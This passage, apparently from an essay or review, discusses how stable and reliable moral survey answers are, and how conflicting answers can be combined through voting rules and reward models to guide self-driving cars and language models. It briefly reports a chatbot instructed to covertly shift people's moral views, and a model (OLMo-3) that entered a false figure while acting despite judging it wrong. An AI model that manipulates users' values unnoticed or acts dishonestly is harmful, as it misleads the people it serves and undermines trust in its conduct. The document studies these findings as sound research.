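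Language models learn from people's ratings and may pick up the same sensitivity. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a model trained to moderate content can reproduce its raters' reactions to wording instead of any stable public standard.

### The same patients a few days later

People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and every session included the same six pairs. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, participants hardly ever changed their answer to a pair on which nearly everybody agreed. On the pairs that divided people, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. They took longer over these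 departures than over their usual answers, so haste does not seem to be the reason.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated this on a larger scale. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in things like the years of life they would gain, their dependants and their past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order.

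Response stability is the share of times a person gives their own most common answer to a repeated case. Someone who sees the same pair of patients ten times and picks patient A eight times scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

If someone picks patient A with a probability of 0.8 each time, two surveys of that person will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is well above the 20 per cent rate of inconsistent answers. Someone who clicked at random ten times would give their more frequent answer about 62 per cent of the time on average, not 50 per cent, because one answer usually comes out ahead by chance.

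Model stability is how consistent the rule behind the answers is between sessions. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each session's 60 choices, used the models from two sessions to predict choices on the same 10,000 new pairs, and measured how much the predictions agreed beyond chance. If two models agree on 80 per cent of the pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased.

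This measure needs caution because 60 choices are too few to determine anyone's rule precisely. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with an artificial respondent that always applied one fixed rule, and models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs. Models fitted to a real person's separate sessions agreed on 83 per cent, and models of two different people agreed on 78 per cent. Much of the apparent change in people's rules might therefore have appeared even if nobody's rule had changed.

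People whose answers are less stable are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who were less stable on both measures with the 147 who were more stable on both. Models trained on each person's own answers were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for the less stable group. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everybody's answers, but it was less accurate than the individual models for every group. In most of the tests, models of the less stable group also became less accurate over time.

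The general public's answers are probably less stable than these figures suggest. The researchers kept only those of the 1,410 participants who came back at least twice and passed every attention check, and they were presumably the more careful ones. Most visitors to the Moral Machine made too few choices for anyone to tell whether they would choose the same way again.

### What the choices leave out

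A record of choices does not contain the reasons for them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans while they decided which patients should get a kidney. Half of them used cut-offs or otherwise transformed the facts about patients. One counted only whether a patient had children, because they thought losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Noothigattu and colleagues' model uses fixed weights, so it would give the second child as much weight as the first. Other participants gave weight to time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought dialysis becomes dangerous.

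In the interviews, some people counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might ruin the new kidney, and others because they thought he had brought the illness on himself. Both groups chose the sober patient. If the drinker has since been through treatment, people who worry about the new kidney have a reason to change their answer, but people who blame him for the illness may not.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while explaining their answers. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, but then used them after realising that they might indicate quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information might change their minds. An online survey would have recorded only their choice of patient A or patient B, without these doubts and changes of mind.

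Experts' answers can also shift when the details of a case change. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 people who design, test or regulate self-driving cars. They described two crashes in which somebody had to die, asked what the car should do, and then altered the details to see whether the answer would change. Thirteen experts kept both answers, 16 changed at least one, and 11 wavered without settling on a new position. The other six avoided the question, including one who suggested that the car toss a coin.

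Seventeen of the experts appealed to the number of lives, some to justify a new answer and some to defend the old one. An expert who lets the car hit one pedestrian, but changes his mind when the interviewer adds more people on that side of the road, is applying the same principle to new facts. Another expert thought that cars belong on the road and pedestrians on the pavement, so he would not let the car mount the pavement even to save several passengers. His answer stayed the same because it did not depend on the number of lives. Counting changed answers would make the first expert look less principled than the second. The participants who redirected a second electric shock to spread the pain were likewise responding to a change in the case.

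### Noise or second thoughts

The main difficulty with unstable answers is that response stability doesn't show why someone's answer changed. Some people change their answers because they are tired or careless, and a machine should not learn from those changes. Others have thought about the case and now see it better, so their new answers should replace the old ones. Suppose Dora and Emil each see the same pair of patients twice in each of five sessions.

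| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Response stability | Sessions with two matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | B, B | 0.6 | 5 |
| Emil | A, B | B, A | B, B | A, B | B, A | 0.6 | 1 |

Dora and Emil get the same score, about what random clicking would produce, even though Dora changed her mind only once and Emil never settled on a view. A voting system that fitted one set of weights to all ten answers would treat both as nearly indifferent and give them little influence, despite Dora's now firm view. To tell them apart, a designer has to repeat cases within a session as well as between sessions.

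Even Dora's tidy record does not prove that she changed her mind after reflection. Keswani and colleagues found that people who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired, and the researchers say that choices alone cannot show which.

A lasting change can also come from outside persuasion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a 2026 experiment, 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The participants did not notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Their records would look like Dora's. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to update a model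 as a population's values shift, and tests it on simulated people from different centuries. Anyone using such a method on real people would have to decide which shifts to follow.

To find out why Dora's answer changed, a designer would need more than the repeated pair. If she has decided that past crimes should not count, her answers should also change in other pairs where crimes had been decisive, and stay the same elsewhere. The designer could show her both answers when she is rested and ask which one she stands by, and why. If she had been skipping facts to save effort, she would probably consider them again once reminded. He should also ask whether she keeps the new answer after hearing the best objection to it and learning what prompted the change. These tests are not conclusive, because people are good at inventing reasons for what they have already done. But he would have much better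 reason to treat an answer that passes all of them as her considered view than to rely on her latest answer alone.

Emil's case is different because he may be either indifferent or torn, which Flanigan and Si treat as separate states. One way to tell would be to add a year to the life patient A stands to gain. If Emil is indifferent, the extra year should make him choose A every time. If he is torn between a mother of young children and a man who has waited nine years, he will probably still waver. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report that they cannot decide. In their simulations, a program that accepted such reports needed considerably fewer questions to learn what people wanted. A kidney exchange could then draw lots between two patients when most people are undecided, instead of treating an arbitrary choice by Emil as a reason to prefer one of them.

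Repeated and deliberative surveys would supply much of this evidence, but they have drawbacks. Only 132 of the 1,410 people in the kidney study completed all five sessions and passed the checks, and people willing to do that much are not a cross-section of the public. Discussion takes even longer, and whoever chooses the background material can steer the result. It would make sense to run a large, cheap survey first, with some questions repeated and some reworded, to find out which answers change, and to hold discussions only on those questions. For self-driving cars, discussion time is better spent on whether the car should ignore a pedestrian's age than on whether it should ignore their sex. Participants should know before they start what the car will do if it ignores age.

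## Do the answers determine one rule?

Even if people's survey answers are sincere, stable from one month to the next, and not produced by a quirk of wording, someone other than the respondents still has to choose which question counts, combine conflicting answers, and apply the result to cases the survey left out. Each of these decisions can change what the car does.

### Which question counts?

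Bonnefon and colleagues asked Americans about morality, buying and the law, and the answers point to different rules.

| Question | Answer | Rule it points to |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most moral way to program the car? | Median of 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths) | Every car minimises deaths |
| How likely are you to buy it for yourself? | Median of 50 for the protective car and 19 for the utilitarian car | Cars protect their passengers |
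| Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average support below 50 out of 100 | No common rule; makers and buyers decide |

A larger sample would not help, because it would only make the same three results more precise. A designer can't average them either, since they answer different questions. Bonnefon and colleagues name buyers, manufacturers and governments as the groups that might decide. A manufacturer will ask what people would buy, while an ethics committee will ask what is right.

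Asking the public which question should count might not settle the matter. Someone would have to word that question too, and people who exempt their own cars from the moral rule might well do so again when answering it.

### The car people will buy

A regulator might choose the question about buying because a car can save lives only if people buy it. Invented figures show how strong this argument can be. Suppose 100 people die each year if humans do all the driving, 10 if everyone has a protective car, and 9 if everyone has a utilitarian car. Suppose also that deaths fall in proportion to the share of drivers who switch, and that 59 per cent would switch to the protective car but only 21 per cent to the utilitarian one.

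| Car on sale | Deaths from the new cars | Deaths from human drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 0.59 × 10 = 5.9 | 0.41 × 100 = 41 | 46.9 |
| Utilitarian | 0.21 × 9 = 1.9 | 0.79 × 100 = 79 | 80.9 |

The utilitarian car would be safer if everyone adopted it, but here it leads to 34 more deaths a year than the protective car. For it to do as well, 58.4 per cent of drivers would have to adopt it. Even a car that never killed anyone would need 53.1 per cent. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the gap in adoption rather than on the difference between 9 and 10 deaths.

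That gap is the weakest part of the calculation. The figures of 59 and 21 are the median ratings from Study 6 for an unregulated and a regulated car. A median of 21 means that half the respondents gave a rating of 21 or less, not that 21 per cent would buy the car. Even if every rating were an accurate probability, the expected share of buyers would be the mean, which could be anywhere from about 10 to about 60 when the median is 21, and from about 30 to about 80 when it is 59. The difference between the two sets of ratings was far too large to be chance, so the unregulated car probably would sell better, but we can't tell from the medians by how much.

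The ratings also may not predict what people will buy, because buyers will consider the price and what their neighbours drive. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects feeling at the very beginning of a public debate and may not last. If it closes and everyone eventually buys a self-driving car however it is programmed, the utilitarian rule would save one more life a year. A government that accepted the argument might therefore allow protective cars at first and change the rule later, or subsidise utilitarian cars from the start.

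The argument also relies on a moral standard that the buyers' answers do not supply. It counts the protective car as better because fewer people die, and respondents thought minimising deaths was most moral. The answers about buying serve only to forecast what people will buy. This seems to me the right use for them, but it requires the regulator to have already decided that the goal is to minimise deaths.

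### A majority against every rule

Now suppose everyone agrees on the question, and three equally large groups rank three rules for a car.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimise deaths | Protect passengers | Stay in lane |
| 2 | Protect passengers | Stay in lane | Minimise deaths |
| 3 | Stay in lane | Minimise deaths | Protect passengers |

Each ranking is reasonable. People in the third group, for instance, may dislike a car that selects its victims, but think that if it must select them, it should kill as few people as possible. Groups 1 and 3 prefer minimising deaths to protecting passengers, groups 1 and 2 prefer protecting passengers to staying in lane, and groups 2 and 3 prefer staying in lane to minimising deaths. Whichever rule a ministry adopts, two-thirds of the public would prefer the same alternative. If a parliament votes between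 two rules and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes chooses the rule.

This is a voting cycle, and it might seem to be a defect of majority voting that a cleverer method could avoid. A theorem that the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits that hope. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out its conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

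1. It works for any rankings that people may have.
2. It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions, meaning that the collective ranking follows one person's preferences, whatever everyone else wants. A designer who works from rankings must therefore either accept a dictatorship or give up at least one condition. Most voting methods give up the fourth, so whether cars protect passengers or minimise deaths can depend on what people think of a third option, staying in lane. The theorem does not show that real opinion about cars contains a cycle, or that all methods are equally bad.

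Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and options A, B and C. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second | C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places, then compare the other two | A, by 12 votes to 11 |
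| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle | B |

All three methods are respectable, and the ballots do not say which to use.

Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system averages utilities. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to this method because it uses numbers as well as rankings, but the method assumes that a point of utility means the same for everyone. The invented utilities below for the three groups match the rankings above.

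| | Minimise deaths | Protect passengers | Stay in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | **19** | 12 |
| Total if group 3's points count double | 18 | 19 | **22** |

Protecting passengers wins, but staying in lane wins instead if group 3 cares twice as much about the outcome as the other groups do. Doubling group 3's numbers doesn't change its ranking of the options, so the ranking can't show whether the doubling is right. Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds that the shares of people who choose each option generally cannot show which option has the higher average utility, even when there are only two options.

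Averaging can also give minorities less than a proportional say. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied Noothigattu and colleagues' method in a simplified population of two groups, with no disagreement inside either group. On their formula, if everyone answers honestly and a 30 per cent minority disagrees with the majority on half of all cases, the minority gets its way in about 26 per cent of the disputes. If it disagrees on five cases in six, it gets its way in only about 13 per cent. When both groups exaggerate to pull the average their way, there may be no stable outcome, but whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

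Feffer and colleagues discuss drawing one voter at random and following that person's preferences, which gives nobody a reason to lie. Halpern and colleagues describe a more complex lottery. It chooses the option that beats all the others if there is one, and otherwise divides the chances among the options in the cycle. For the three groups above, it would give each rule a one-in-three chance. This treats the groups fairly, and it would suit a charity that distributes food every day. On the road, identical crashes would end differently, and a pedestrian couldn't know which rule the approaching car would follow. Whether that compromise is fair or absurd is a further moral question.

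### Whose answers?

Every method also needs a list of voters, who could be people or countries. Suppose cars will follow one rule in three countries. The largest has 60 million people, of whom 70 per cent want cars to spare the young. The other two have 20 million each, of whom 40 per cent want this. If each person has one vote, a rule to spare the young passes with 58 per cent (42 + 8 + 8 million out of 100 million). If each country has one vote and follows its majority, the rule fails by two to one.

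Researchers have already had to make this choice with the Moral Machine's data. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes an experiment that used a model of each country as a voter, because individual visitors had made too few decisions to be modelled accurately. A single model trained on everybody's answers leaned towards majority opinion. The shortage of data is a good practical reason to group people by country, but it doesn't show that a country is the right unit for deciding who lives.

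Separate rules for different groups would avoid the contest between them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that when groups disagree strongly it may make sense to build several systems, much as friends who can't agree on a restaurant may split up. For cars, the argument from legitimacy favours the people who use the roads where the car drives, since they bear the risk. A car driven from France, which is in the Moral Machine's Southern cluster, to a neighbouring country in the Western cluster would then change its rule at the border. That is tolerable, as drivers already obey different speed limits in different countries. But the minority within each country would still be subject to the majority's rule, and if the majority favoured people of high status, the country's cars would too.

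Unlike a self-driving car, a language model isn't tied to the people of one place. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom talked to several of 21 language models in late 2023 and scored the replies. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. The paper also used the scores to simulate 100 people from an American sample choosing one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, their choice suited the population as a whole somewhat better than the choice of a representative hundred, but it suited non-white people worse. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when Americans saw it beside three others.

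### When nobody is certain to die

In most of the surveys, someone was certain to die, but a real car will have to compare chances. Suppose a person would not sacrifice a passenger to save one pedestrian but would do so to save ten, as most respondents in the 2015 surveys seem to have thought. Her answers would fit any value for a passenger's life between one and ten pedestrians' lives.

The car could also face a choice between risks. If it swerves, there is a 0.2 chance that its passenger will die. If it stays on course, there is a 0.1 chance that three pedestrians will die.

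| Passenger's weight | Sacrifice for one? | Sacrifice for ten? | Expected loss if it swerves | Expected loss if it stays | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No | Yes | 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 | Swerve |
| 5 | No | Yes | 0.2 × 5 = 1.00 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 | Stay |

Both weights fit everything she said, and they give opposite instructions. The dividing line is a weight of 1.5.

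More questions of the same kind help only up to a point. Two people with weights of 1.2 and 1.8 give the same answers about one passenger and any whole number of pedestrians. Both say no for one pedestrian and yes for two or more. Yet the car should swerve under a weight of 1.2 and stay under a weight of 1.8, which puts the expected loss from swerving at 0.36. A researcher could distinguish the two people by asking about two passengers and three pedestrians, or by asking about risks directly.

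An article in The Conversation made the same objection to the Moral Machine in 2018. Suppose a car must accept either a 10 per cent chance of killing a child or a 50 per cent chance of killing a pensioner. If it minimises expected loss, it should protect the child only if the child's life counts more than five times as much as the pensioner's. The website's visitors preferred to spare the young, but their choices don't show whether they valued a child's life that much more. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. Their model assigns numbers to outcomes, and a programmer could multiply these by probabilities, but the numbers reflect how consistently people chose when death was certain.

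A designer who multiplies a loss by its probability is making an assumption about what people want. Someone may refuse to let a car kill her for certain and still accept a small risk for the sake of others, as Krügel and Uhl's participants apparently did. If the designer used her answers about certain death to set the weight on her life, the car would protect her more than she wants. Others may think three deaths in one crash are worse than three separate deaths. A survey could ask about all this, but the designer still has to decide which risks to ask about and what formula to fit to the replies.

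### From a car to a language model

A self-driving car has to steer somewhere, but a language model may give advice, refuse to give it, or act on someone's behalf. An answer to a trolley problem means something different in each case.

Suppose the hospital manager asks which of two wards should get the last ventilators, and 80 per cent of people surveyed would send them where they will save more patients. The model's developer then knows which outcome people prefer, but not whether the model should recommend that outcome, set out the considerations on both sides, or ask about the hospital's own policy. Unlike a car, an adviser can also report a disagreement. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a voting method that picks several replies that together represent the raters, and then merges them into one answer. The manager would learn that people favour different wards and why, and nobody would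 have to break a cycle.

The manager will allocate the ventilators even if the AI refuses to advise, so refusing is not equivalent to keeping a car in its lane. The effect of advising someone to do nothing also depends on what was already going to happen. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In the first version of one pair, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you ask. In the second, the friend will do so unless you stop them. A model that answers "no" both times recommends inaction twice, but the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies in the second. The models answered "no" to both versions in 6 to 55 per cent of the pairs. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas likely to produce this pattern, and the average fell from about 30 per cent to about 17 with randomly selected ones. The models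 are also small or dated by late 2026. Still, if people want a car to stay in lane, a developer needs to know whether they prefer the result or dislike the intervention, because these reasons lead to different advice in the deer case.

A model that runs the hospital's allocation software has to choose, as a car does, so teaching it to agree with the public's judgement may not be enough. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave five small open models 248 scenarios twice, first asking which option somebody else should choose and then putting the model in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital clerk can earn her department a bonus, and perhaps save her job, by entering a false average waiting time. OLMo-3 judged that she should enter the true figure, but when it played the clerk it entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. In about a fifth of the scenarios that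 Reblitz-Richardson could score, it took an option it had called wrong. Three of the five models showed no such gap. Two of the models were built from the same base and only one of them showed the gap, so the cause seems to lie in the later training.

When the models reasoned before acting, their choices came closer to their judgements. But where following a written rule would harm an absent third party, reasoning moved OLMo-3 towards obeying the rule. Although none of these scenarios was a trolley case, they suggest a danger that more careful reasoning could lead a model to apply a publicly approved rule in the kind of case the public failed to foresee.

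Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour by asking people to choose between replies, not by asking them about trolley problems. They train a scoring program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. Conitzer and colleagues argue that this process already combines conflicting opinions, but that nobody has chosen how. They want developers to use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions that includes Arrow's theorem, to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. One of their proposals is to have each member of a jury rank the same replies, merge the rankings by a stated voting rule, and train the model on the result.

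The method of combining answers can matter even when everyone gives simple scores. Suppose a rater thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the developer takes the average, an honest score produces 5, while a score of 0 lowers the result to 4, closer to what the rater wants. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way, so the rater gains nothing by lying.

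Halpern and colleagues support this argument by identifying the voting rule that the usual training applies. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the training ranks replies as a Borda count does, where a reply gets one point for each reply that a rater ranks below it. This favours replies that many people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate, and adding a near-copy of a reply can change the result. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer a reply that favours ward A, and 45 prefer one that favours ward B, so ward A wins. Then add a clumsier version of the second reply, which everyone ranks just below the original. Ward A gets 2 × 55 = 110 points and the original reply for ward B gets 55 + 2 × 45 = 145, so ward B wins although nobody has changed their mind about the wards. This is a practical problem because language models produce paraphrases all the time.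 Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to groups of similar replies, but a developer still has to define "similar".

Some recent papers object to using preferences as the starting point, even with better voting methods. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) questions the assumption that preferences adequately represent values, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how AI should behave but not as the final standard. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that a non-negotiable floor should come first, even though it would exclude a great many preferences people actually have. It also warns that negotiation among people whose values violate the floor may endorse those values.

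Conitzer and colleagues could accept a floor, since a developer can remove options before anyone votes. Social choice theory does not determine where the floor should be, and if the public has to set it, the problems of combining answers arise again. A floor also does not replace a voting method. It might forbid the model to allocate ventilators by race, but the manager would still need to know whether to favour the ward with more patients or the one with the sickest patients. People who respect the floor will disagree about that, and a developer who trains a model on their ratings will settle the disagreement by some method, whether or not anyone chose it.
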